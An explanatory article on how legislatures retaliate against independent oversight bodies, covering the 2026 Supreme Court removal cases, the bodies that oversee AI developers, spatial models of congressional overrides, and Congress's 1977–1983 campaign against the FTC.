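# Legislative backlash against independent bodies that oversee AI developers

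## Independent oversight bodies and how a legislature can reach them

An independent oversight body is a court, agency, board or private organisation that judges the conduct of others and has some protection from the politicians and companies its judgments affect. Examples include central banks, competition regulators, accounting standard-setters and constitutional courts. Here, *ruling* means any decision by such a body that burdens or harms someone, whether it is a court judgment, regulation, technical standard, order, audit result or published finding that embarrasses a company.

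Independent oversight bodies are never completely protected from the legislature. Most get their powers from a statute, which the legislature can amend. Backlash is when a legislature responds to the burdens a ruling imposed by trying to reverse the decision, cut the body's powers or funding, or abolish it. This now matters in AI policy because governments have begun to set up bodies that judge frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These bodies are young and have issued few rulings, so nearly everything known about backlash comes from older institutions.

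### The parts of independence

A body's independence depends on who appoints and removes its members, who funds it, who sets its jurisdiction and who can reverse its rulings. A body can be independent in some of these respects and not others. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms and Congress does not control their budget, but Congress wrote their mandate and can rewrite it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has always depended on Congress for its funding.

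| Part | Usual protection | How a legislature attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Fixed terms; for-cause removal protection, under which an official can lose the job only for misconduct or neglect and not for policy disagreement | Repeal the protection, add seats, refuse to confirm nominees |
| Money | Fees or earnings of the body's own | Cut the budget, or attach a limitation rider: a clause in a spending law that forbids the agency to use its money for a named purpose |
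| Jurisdiction | A constitution or a broadly worded statute | Jurisdiction stripping, which removes a class of cases or subjects; preemption, by which a higher government's law displaces the laws and regulators of a lower one |
| Finality of rulings | Review by courts alone | Override: a law that reverses one ruling and leaves the body's powers intact |

Abolition affects all four at once, and a legislature can abolish a body without a vote by letting its charter expire. Congress gave the First Bank of the United States, an early central bank, a charter with an end date and let it expire in 1811. The president appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, but that insulation did not protect the bank when its own charter came up for renewal. Congress voted to extend the charter in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill and the charter lapsed.

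A court-curbing bill, which would restrict a court's powers, membership or remedies, may lead judges to soften later rulings even if it fails. Softening rulings to avoid backlash is called anticipatory restraint, and it is hard to detect because it doesn't produce a law.

### Removal protection after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

The US Supreme Court changed the rules on removal on 29 June 2026, when it decided two cases about officials President Trump had tried to dismiss.

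The first concerned the FTC. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could by law remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld this protection.

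In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in one president, that officers who wield it do so as the president's assistants, and that a president cannot answer for assistants whom he cannot dismiss. The FTC wields that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, under some 80 statutes. Its removal protection was therefore unconstitutional. *Humphrey's Executor* had rested on the view that the FTC exercised no executive power, and the majority overruled what was left of it. Justice Thomas joined all but one part of the opinion. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented, arguing that the decision unsettled a practice dating to the first modern independent agency, in 1887.

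The holding covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will, because the majority treated any agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties as exercising executive power. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), lists the federal energy, consumer-product and nuclear regulators among the agencies at risk. The Court left open whether the ruling applies to specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, and did not directly address lower-ranking officers.

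The U.S. Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. A district court ordered that she remain in office while she fought the dismissal, and the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to suspend that order in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts again wrote for the majority, joined by Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson. They ruled on the narrow ground that the Federal Reserve Act entitled Cook to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that she had received neither.

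Although the government had not disputed that the for-cause protection was constitutional, the majority upheld it on historical grounds in reply to a dissent by Thomas. It reasoned that the early Congresses had chartered two national banks and kept them largely outside the president's control, so the founding generation had accepted that monetary policy should be free of political interference. Roberts also pointed to the Federal Reserve's control of its own budget and to the role of privately owned regional banks in its decisions. He added that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would have that in mind when deciding how to vote, which describes anticipatory restraint without using the term.

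The scope of the exception is unclear. Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy to qualify, a question that Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) lists as unresolved. The majority warned in a footnote that Congress might not be able to give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, so placing an AI regulator there to gain its protection from removal seems unlikely to work.

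Cook is not secure either, because the justices did not decide whether the allegations amount to cause and left Trump free to try again with proper procedure. He set up a three-member committee of inquiry in October 2026, and Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the committee's closed hearing. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) that Cook will not attend, according to her lawyers, who call the outcome predetermined.

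Both cases were disputes with a president, but they matter for legislative backlash because Congress lost a way to protect agencies while keeping its ways of attacking them. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still take back a commission's powers, abolish it or divide its work among other bodies. Less visibly, if the law requires a quorum, the Senate can stop a commission from acting by not confirming new members.

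For-cause protection never guarded against any of this. Roberts even quoted an earlier opinion saying that agencies freed from the president often become more subservient to Congress. But Justice Gorsuch argued in his concurrence that a president who now controls an agency has reason to veto a bill that would weaken it, so Congress may need a supermajority to pass one. If Gorsuch is right, US agencies are now somewhat safer from a Congress at odds with the president, but more exposed to one that agrees with him.

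### Backlash and ordinary correction

A law that narrows a body's powers is not always backlash. It may correct a body that has gone beyond its mandate, as when an agency with authority over misleading advertising starts to regulate prices, or a court reads a statute in a way its drafters never intended. Amending the law in such cases is ordinary supervision and part of the legislature's job. A law is backlash when the legislature is reacting to the burden a ruling imposes, even if the ruling was within the body's mandate.

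Legislatures can use the same instruments to correct an agency or to retaliate against it, and their motives are hard to observe. Legislators who dislike a ruling will almost always claim that the agency overreached. It helps to know whether a court had already found that the agency exceeded its powers, and whether the new law sets a general rule or only rescues the companies that lost. It also helps to know whether the agency can still do the rest of its job, as it could after a correction but not after being defunded. Many cases are mixed, and no test will classify them cleanly.

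Congress could respond to *Cook* with either correction or backlash. Amending the Federal Reserve Act to list the permitted causes for removal, or to say what sort of hearing a governor gets, would be correction. The Congressional Research Service mentions both options, and Roberts came close to inviting such a change when he wrote that any change must come from Congress. It would be backlash if Congress barred federal courts from hearing removal cases because the justices had kept Cook in her post.

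Some cuts to an agency's powers fit neither category. Gorsuch and the *Slaughter* dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers had it known that the president would control them. If Congress withdrew those powers now, it would shrink the FTC considerably, but it would be responding to the agency's loss of independence from the president rather than to anything the FTC had ruled.

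### The bodies that oversee AI developers

As of December 2026, few of the bodies that oversee AI developers can issue a binding ruling on a frontier model. The clear exception is the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. The rest test, audit or assess, and depend on others to act on their findings.

| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Power to bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | No statute of its own; an office in the Commerce Department | Yearly appropriations | None; testing is voluntary |
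| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, not an Act of Parliament | Government budget | None; tests models by agreement |
| EU AI Office | AI Act of 2024 and a Commission decision | EU budget | Corrective orders and fines, in the Commission's name |
| National authorities in the EU | AI Act and national law | National budgets | Orders and fines, mainly over AI systems in use |
| Auditors under Illinois law | State statute signed in July 2026 | Private | Developers must undergo the audit; the auditor reports findings |
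| Independent verification organizations (IVOs), Connecticut | State statute creating a pilot | Private | Assessment of AI systems |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary commitment of September 2026 | The companies themselves | None |

CAISI tests models that developers choose to submit, and developers can withdraw at any time, Sexton (2026) stresses in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton puts the center's budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gives $10 million, about one-eighth of what the UK institute receives. Either way, the money comes through a department that depends on yearly spending bills, such as the one described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations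 Bill, 2027*. A House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsors were still hoping for passage in late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

The administration has renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older name remains common. The Associated Press found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That claim is thinly sourced, while the halt in publication is better supported because members of Congress began asking about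 it in August. This pressure came from the executive branch, so it isn't legislative backlash, but the center has little means of resisting it without a statute, a secure budget or a head with protected tenure.

The US government can stop a model, but a cabinet member holds that power. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them for everyone. Sexton attributes the order to another company's report of a way around Fable's safeguards, not to a systematic evaluation.

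The UK institute has far more money than CAISI but no more authority over developers. Rost (2026) compares six AI governance arrangements in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems. That is a fair description of Britain and America, but it fits the European Union less well. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, require them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose those fines from 2 August 2026.

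The AI Office is part of the Commission, and its staff are Commission officials with no separate tenure as regulators, so it is not independent in the sense that the FTC once was. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, but national governments fund them. The EU's legislators can amend the whole scheme, while a company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine.

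Some American states have turned to private assessors. Illinois was the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has a pilot that lets state-approved independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess AI systems, according to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026). Virginia has also moved toward the IVO model. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that *Slaughter* has ruled out a federal AI commission whose members are protected from removal by the president, and that this makes private assessors more attractive because a president cannot fire them.

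An assessor can be safe from politicians and still depend financially on the company it judges. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work more closely, reporting became more accurate and pollution fell.

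The auditors promised under the White House accord of 29 September 2026 have the weakest legal protection. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and which standards they will apply. On 3 December the White House announced that the six signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the accord has no basis in statute, Congress has no law to repeal, and an auditor could not invoke one if a company dismissed it after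 an unwelcome finding.

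## How a costly ruling leads to a legislative response

Legislatures leave most rulings alone, including many they dislike. Passing a law against a ruling usually requires someone with enough at stake to campaign for it, legislators who take up the complaint, and, hardest to get, the consent of everyone who could block the bill.

### Who has reason to complain

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a ruling costs five companies $100 million each and saves 100 million consumers $10 each. The consumers gain $1 billion, twice what the companies lose. But each company has reason to spend millions on reversing the ruling, and knows the campaign might fail without its contribution. No consumer would spend more than $10 to defend the ruling, and each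 can leave the work to others and still keep the saving. If everyone reasons this way, only the companies will lobby.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson made a similar distinction, sorting policies by whether their burdens and benefits fall on few people or many. When the burdens fall on a few and many benefit, Wilson thought, the policy normally needs an "entrepreneur", a politician or campaigner who rouses the public, often after a scandal or disaster. Regulators created this way are vulnerable later, because public attention moves on while the companies remain subject to the regulator's rulings for as long as it exists.

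If a ruling helps one industry and hurts another, both have reason to organise, and legislators hear from both. A ruling against a frontier developer may or may not help another business in this way. Safety testing mostly benefits the public at large, but a competitor might gain a lot from an order that kept a rival's model off the market.

### How the complaint reaches legislators

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which takes time. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies and complain when something is wrong. Such rules can give these groups access to information, the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court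 and help with collective action, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the paper (2020).

A legislature that relies on fire alarms, meaning complaints from outside parties, can be well informed even when it looks idle. But it will hear mostly from people who noticed the ruling and had the resources to respond. If Olson's argument holds, these will often be companies.

Calls for a legislature to overturn a ruling sometimes come from inside the body that made it. *Congressional Overrides, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) quotes dissents in which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg urged Congress to correct the Supreme Court's narrow readings of employment discrimination law. In 2013 she called for "yet another Civil Rights Restoration Act". The changes she wanted stood to benefit workers at employers' expense.

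Legislators respond to only some complaints about agencies. In *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, Bellodi studied 13 million public comments on proposed rules and where the commenters lived. When many people or groups from a legislator's own district opposed a rule, the legislator was more likely to criticise the agency on social media, ask it privately for information and call its officials to testify. Self-interest may explain part of this, since committees can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents (MacDonald and McGrath 2016).

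Voters rarely connect an agency's decision with their own representative, and most legislators lack the expertise to challenge an agency credibly. Legislators do so anyway partly because lobbyists do much of the work for them, according to *What Happens After the Alarm* (Hall and Miler, 2008).

Hall and Miler studied a fight over air pollution. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot, which would have been expensive for steelmakers, mines, power companies and others. Hall and Miler asked 15 leading lobbyists how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House committee in charge. They then counted the arguments each member made for or against the rule in letters to the EPA and at five hearings.

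Industry lobbyists had about twice as many contacts with the committee as health and environmental groups did. Both sides mostly contacted legislators who already agreed with them. Industry contacted its allies more than three times as often as undecided members and almost six times as often as opponents, so its aim was probably not to change minds. Lobbyists gave their allies data, analysis and draft questions. One described "panic calls" from congressional staff who needed questions just before a hearing.

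Help from industry lobbyists seems to have led friendly legislators to argue more against the rule. Hall and Miler estimate that such a legislator would make about 2.5 arguments against it with no contact from the lobbyists, four after 30 contacts and more than 12 after 80. Campaign contributions had no detectable effect.

The environmental groups got at least as much out of each contact as industry did. Thirty contacts raised the number of arguments an ally made from about one to almost four. Industry's advantage was that it had more contacts. It had 30 or more with each of nine members, while the environmental groups had more than 30 with only one. So the people speaking for the diffuse benefits of clean air were active and effective, contrary to what a crude reading of Olson would predict.

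This is a single case, and an unusually prominent one. Lobbyists may also have sought out the members they expected to be most active anyway. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign of it, but a committee of 51 is a small sample for such a test. Industry did not stop the rule, which President Clinton approved in June 1997. Two legislators introduced bills to reverse it, but a bill would have needed majorities in both chambers and then either the signature of the president who had just approved the rule or enough votes to override his veto.

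### Who can block the law

Political scientists use a spatial model to work out when a law of this kind can pass. *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (Ferejohn and Shipan, 1990) applied one to agencies. The model places policies on a line, here running from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (the strictest possible). Each participant has an *ideal point*, the policy it likes best, and prefers policies closer to that point. A *veto player* is a participant whose consent a new law needs. The *gridlock interval* runs from the lowest to the highest ideal point among the veto players. No law can move a policy that already lies in this interval, because any move would take it further from at least one veto player's ideal point, and that player would refuse.

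Suppose the House wants 4, the president 5 and the Senate 6, and an independent body issues a ruling at 9, its own preferred point. All three veto players would rather have 6 than 9. The Senate would accept even the House's preferred 4 over the ruling, because 4 is two points from the Senate's ideal and 9 is three points away. Congress will therefore override the ruling, and the new policy will fall between 4 and 6, depending on who controls the drafting.

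If the body had ruled at 6, the ruling would have stood. The House and the president would have preferred something more lenient, but the Senate already had what it wanted and would have blocked any change. A body that can foresee this does better to rule at 6 than to rule at 9 and perhaps end up with 4. This kind of restraint is hard to detect, which is one reason scholars still dispute whether Congress controlled the FTC in the 1970s. An article from the Cato Institute was an attempt to settle that question with data.

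Suppose an election moves the House to 2 and both the president and the Senate to 3. The gridlock interval shrinks to the range from 2 to 3. The ruling at 6, which was within the old interval, is now at least three points from each of them, so Congress can replace it with something much weaker.

So far the example has ignored the scarce floor time and bargaining effort needed to pass a law. Suppose these burdens offset one point of policy gain for each veto player, so that each will agree only if the law brings policy more than one point closer to its ideal. Before the election, a ruling at 7 would now survive because the Senate could gain at most one point from a law against it. The safe range grows by one point at each end.

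| | House | President | Senate | Safe rulings if laws are free | Safe rulings if a law costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
| After the election | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |

A one-point cost would not protect the ruling at 9 before the election or the ruling at 6 after it. In both cases a law could move policy three points closer to every veto player, so the cost would have to reach three points to deter them.

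Lobbying probably matters most by reducing the effort legislators need to act against a ruling. If a company's lobbyists draft the bill, write the questions and supply the evidence, legislators have less work to do, and the range of rulings a regulator can make without provoking a response narrows. Hall and Miler measured letters and remarks at hearings, not laws, so this is an inference from their work. If it is right, a regulator whose rulings hurt a few well-organised companies has less room to go against legislators' wishes than one whose rulings hurt people who can't organise, even if legislators dislike both sets of rulings equally.

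The model assumes that everyone knows where a ruling lies on the scale, but *Revolving Gridlock*, a book that explains US policy from Carter to Clinton in similar terms, gives legislators' uncertainty a large role. In the EPA fight, the two sides disagreed about how harmful soot of a particular size was to health, and therefore about whether the new limits were strict or merely adequate.

The model also assumes that the ruling stands if Congress does nothing. This assumption doesn't hold for spending bills, because the agency loses its money if Congress doesn't pass one. A Senate that would block a separate law against a ruling may accept a limitation rider against it if the alternative is an agency with no budget. Ryan and Minkoff found that Congress makes more use of spending bills to set policy when the gridlock interval is wide, as this reasoning predicts.

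### A test on Supreme Court decisions

Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014), in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, tested the model on the 5,484 decisions the Court issued between 1946 and 1990. They searched the published legislative histories of federal laws to find laws that explicitly overturned, altered or limited one of these decisions. They found 197 overrides within the period, about 3.6% of the decisions. Their count includes 31 decisions based on the Constitution, whereas Christiansen and Eskridge count only laws that respond to the Court's reading of a statute.

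For each year after the Court issued a decision, the researchers then measured how far the decision lay from that year's gridlock interval, which gave them 115,033 observations. They used scores that place justices, members of Congress and presidents on a single left-to-right scale. They gave each decision the score of the median justice in the majority, which is a rough measure because it reflects who voted for the ruling and not what the ruling required.

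Finding the ends of the interval was more complicated than in the example above. Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of both chambers, and since 1975 it has taken 60 senators to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Uribe and colleagues therefore looked for the members whose votes would decide whether a law passed. Under a Democratic president, a law that moves policy to the left needs the vote of the 60th senator, counting from the left. A law that moves policy to the right has to survive a veto, so it needs the votes of both the 34th senator and the 146th representative, also counting from the left. For Republican presidents, they swapped left and right.

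The further a decision lay outside the interval, the more likely Congress was to override it. The estimates control for the decision's age, how often courts had cited it and how much attention Congress was paying to the subject. In any given year, a typical decision inside the interval had a 0.018% chance of being overridden, or about one in 5,600. Disagreement doubled the risk for a decision well outside the interval (two standard deviations beyond the average distance), but only to 0.036%, or about one in 2,800.

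Congress overrode the Court's constitutional decisions less often than its other decisions, but ideological distance raised the risk of an override by about as much for both.

These results support the direction of the model's prediction, but a version that ignored the time and effort of passing a law would predict far too many overrides. In nearly half of the observations, the decision lay outside the gridlock interval, so everyone with the power to block a law should have preferred some alternative. If passing a law took no time or effort, Congress would have overridden all of those decisions at once, but it overrode 197 in 45 years. Some of the gap must come from errors in measuring ideology. The rest suggests that passing a law takes a lot of time and effort, and that more rulings survive because Congress has other things to do than because legislators disagree with each other.

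Congress is also much more likely to override a new ruling than an old one. The estimates imply that the odds of an override fall by roughly 17% a year in the first years after a decision. An election can still put an old ruling at risk, as in the example.

The result also depends on who is assumed to have a veto. It held, though less strongly, when Uribe and colleagues assumed that the president, the median member of each chamber and the median member of the majority party could block legislation. When they counted only the median members of the two chambers, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They had reason to prefer the version with vetoes and filibusters, since other research suggests that party-based models explain legislation better. Still, the finding is not very firm, because one reasonable choice of model can remove it.

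### Bills that are not meant to pass

The spatial model treats a bill as an attempt to change policy, but a legislator may have a different aim. In 1974, the political scientist David Mayhew used the term *position-taking* for public statements that politicians make because voters will like them. A bill attacking an unpopular ruling can serve this purpose well, because its sponsor gets credit on the day of the announcement, whether or not the bill reaches a vote.

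The number of failed bills fits this view. Uribe and colleagues cite Bethany Blackstone's count of congressional responses to the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions between 1995 and 2010. Members introduced 111 bills to override such decisions, and 18 became law. The 111 bills concerned only 43 decisions, so many must have been rival versions or repeats, and the failure rate per bill understates Congress's effectiveness. The sponsors of failed bills may also have sincerely wanted them to pass. But the number of bills clearly overstates the danger to a ruling. The same seems to be true of court-curbing bills, since earlier studies found that ideology predicts who sponsors them but not which ones pass.

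Even a law that passes can be position-taking. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas v. Johnson* that the First Amendment protects people who burn the American flag. Congress quickly made it a crime to destroy a flag, although members knew that the Court would probably strike the law down. The Court did so a year later, in *U.S. v. Eichman*. If members had cared only about policy, they would have had little reason to pass the law.

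Uribe and colleagues think this behaviour is general. They compared cases where the current Court would have accepted an override with cases where it would have preferred to keep the original decision. If legislators cared about the final outcome, ideological distance should have mattered less in the second group, because the Court could undo the override. They found no significant difference and concluded that Congress overrides decisions for short-term political gain.

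That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The second group made up only 2.5% of the observations, and its estimate is so imprecise that the study could easily have missed a real difference. The main result does not settle the question either, because a conservative legislator from a conservative district may vote against a liberal ruling out of conviction or to please voters, and would have the same ideology score in either case.

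The two explanations fit different kinds of rulings. Almost every voter had an opinion on flag burning, but few will ever hear of a technical standard or an audit requirement, so a bill against one wins its sponsor little credit at home. Such a bill is more likely meant to please the companies that have to comply, and they will want the bill to pass.

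## Congress against the Federal Trade Commission, 1977 to 1983

Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, restricted specific proceedings by name, removed subjects from the agency's jurisdiction and vetoed one of its rules. Most of the rules that provoked these actions had only been proposed.

### The rules and the industries they threatened

In 1975 the Magnuson-Moss Act confirmed that the FTC could write rules for a whole industry instead of suing companies one at a time. The agency opened 16 major proceedings within 15 months and three more by the end of 1978, according to *Rules Without Reason*, a 1982 article by Timothy Muris, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau.

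The most controversial proceeding concerned television advertising to children. In 1978 the FTC put forward several options, including a ban on all advertising during programmes aimed at children under eight and a ban on advertising the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay during programmes for children under 12. *The Wages of Zealotry* (Gellhorn, 1980) estimated that children's programmes earned more than $600 million a year from advertising, so broadcasters had as much to lose as cereal makers.

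Another proposal would have made funeral directors give customers itemised price lists and stop misleading them about what the law required. One widow had bought an expensive casket because the funeral director falsely told her she needed it for a cremation. The FTC's staff wanted used-car dealers to inspect each vehicle and disclose its defects, which would have affected some 57,000 businesses. The agency also proposed to regulate the private bodies that write technical standards for products, because established manufacturers could use these standards to shut out competitors.

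Michael Pertschuk became FTC chairman in 1977 and inherited all but three of about 20 proceedings. Children's advertising was his own priority. Gellhorn, a law professor, thought the other rules would not have led to all-out conflict without it. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), Pertschuk admitted that he had expected few politicians to side with junk-food advertisers against children. But the Washington Post, a liberal newspaper, accused the FTC of trying to become a "national nanny", which let opponents present themselves as defenders of parents.

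Pertschuk was a participant with a grievance, but his account describes the opposition in detail. Lobbyists for 32 companies and trade associations worked together against the proposal on children's advertising, and a newspaper reported that the industries had raised $16 million. Other businesses joined together in what a Chamber of Commerce spokesman called the "Victims of the FTC".

Congress normally passes an authorization, which sets what an agency may spend, and then an appropriation, which supplies the money. The FTC had gone without a regular authorization since 1977, and by late 1979 the appropriations committees were threatening to withhold its money until it had one. An industry that could not have got its own bill through Congress could now ask for a clause in the authorization bill, which the agency needed in order to survive. Pertschuk recalled that Republican staff in the Senate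 even invited businesses to send in amendments.

### The bill and the one-day closure

The House passed its version on 27 November 1979 by 321 votes to 63, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 606* (1979). The bill would have allowed either chamber to veto any future FTC rule. It would also have ended the funeral proceeding and an antitrust case against Sunkist, a citrus growers' cooperative. Another clause protected the trademark "Formica", which the FTC wanted to cancel, arguing that the word had become the ordinary name for a material.

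The Senate's bill, passed on 7 February 1980, favoured other industries, including life insurers, broadcasters and businesses that relied on private product standards. Senator Wendell Ford, who led the Senate's negotiators, wanted to combine every special clause from both bills. According to Pertschuk, the plan was for each industry to support the whole package, which might then get enough votes to override a presidential veto.

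By this time labour unions, consumer groups and organisations of elderly people were lobbying for the FTC, and the television programme *60 Minutes* had broadcast footage of senators defending one industry after another. President Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency. On 24 April he met the negotiators from both chambers and told them, issue by issue, what he would accept, and the senators backed down.

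The next day the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, issued an opinion that agencies broke the Antideficiency Act, a nineteenth-century law against unauthorised spending, if they kept working after their money ran out. Until then, agencies had kept working and waited for Congress to pay. The FTC's money ran out on 30 April, while some House members were refusing to release $55 million until Carter signed limits on the agency's powers, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025). The FTC closed on 1 May and sent nearly all of its 1,600 employees home. Congress provided emergency funds within a day.

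Both chambers approved the compromise later that month, and Carter signed it on 28 May. The threat to the agency's funding mattered more than the closure itself, which probably changed little because Carter and the negotiators had settled the main terms a week earlier. In *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 2313*, Carter (1980) called one provision "both unwise and unconstitutional" but explained that the agency's existence was at stake.

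### What the Act took away and what it left

U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (1980) dealt with the aggrieved industries one by one.

| Subject | What the FTC lost | What it kept | End of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's advertising | Rules based on the advertising being unfair | Rules against deceptive advertising, after publishing a draft | None |
| Other advertising | New rules based on unfairness | Unfairness cases against individual advertisers | September 1982 |
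| Funerals | Broader regulation of the industry | Rules on price lists, misrepresentation, threats and forced purchases | September 1982 |
| Product standards | Rules under its main consumer protection power | Possibly rules under an older competition power | None |
| Insurance | Studies on its own initiative | Studies requested by a majority of either chamber's commerce committee | None |
| Farm cooperatives | Money to pursue conduct already exempt from antitrust law | Other cases, including the one against Sunkist | September 1982 |
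| Trademarks | Money to cancel names that had become generic | Challenges on other grounds | September 1982 |

The temporary limits worked like limitation riders, although Congress put them in an authorization. The clause on cooperatives did less than it seemed to, because it protected conduct that was already lawful.

The Act raised the FTC's overall authorization from $70 million for fiscal year 1980 to $75 million for 1981 and $80 million for 1982. The 14% increase over two years was slightly less than inflation. Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980) pointed out in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that the agency also kept its basic enforcement powers. They expected it to return to individual cases and become more cautious about new areas of law.

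Some of the Act was ordinary correction. It required the FTC to give earlier notice of proposed rules and publish an analysis of their costs, benefits and alternatives. The Carter administration had proposed similar changes for other agencies, and Pertschuk accepted them. The clauses about children's advertising, funerals and trademarks are much closer to backlash, since they interfered with particular unfinished proceedings.

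The FTC gave up more than the Act required. It withdrew its petition against Formica on 30 April, before the bill passed. Although the Act let it continue with a rule against deceptive children's advertising, the FTC closed that proceeding in 1981, after its staff found evidence of deception but no workable remedy. By late 1981 it also had not asked either committee to request a new insurance study.

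### The veto of the used-car rule

The provision Carter thought unconstitutional was a legislative veto. The FTC had to send each final rule to both chambers, and the rule would take effect unless both passed a resolution against it within 90 days of continuous session. The resolution did not go to the president, so in the spatial model he was no longer a veto player. Debate in each chamber could last at most ten hours, so a minority of senators could not block the resolution with a filibuster either.

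Congress used this veto once, against the used-car rule, although its own 1975 Act had ordered the FTC to start that proceeding. The commissioners had rejected their staff's plan for compulsory inspections in October 1979. They then considered making inspections optional but requiring dealers to disclose any defects they found. Fifty-one senators wrote to the FTC in September 1980 with objections and mentioned the veto. The commissioners dropped the optional inspections in April 1981.

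The rule the commission adopted that August required only a window sticker that described any warranty and listed major defects the dealer already knew about. *The FTC's Used Car Rule* (Mulock, 1981), a briefing for Congress updated until 1983, reports a commissioner's testimony that the independent dealers' association had supported essentially the same rule in 1979. Dealers then faced the prospect of a stricter rule. Once they could ask Congress for a veto, they had less reason to accept the compromise, and they opposed it as ambiguous and likely to expose them to lawsuits.

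The first attempt to veto the used car rule failed because the congressional session ended 86 days into the 90-day review period, according to Congress's auditing agency (GAO, 1982). The FTC had to resubmit the rule in January 1982. In May the Senate voted against it by 69 to 27 and the House by 286 to 133. FTC commissioner Bailey (1982) noted in *Congressional Veto of FTC Used Car Rule* that Congress had not voted to overturn an FTC rule in the previous 68 years.

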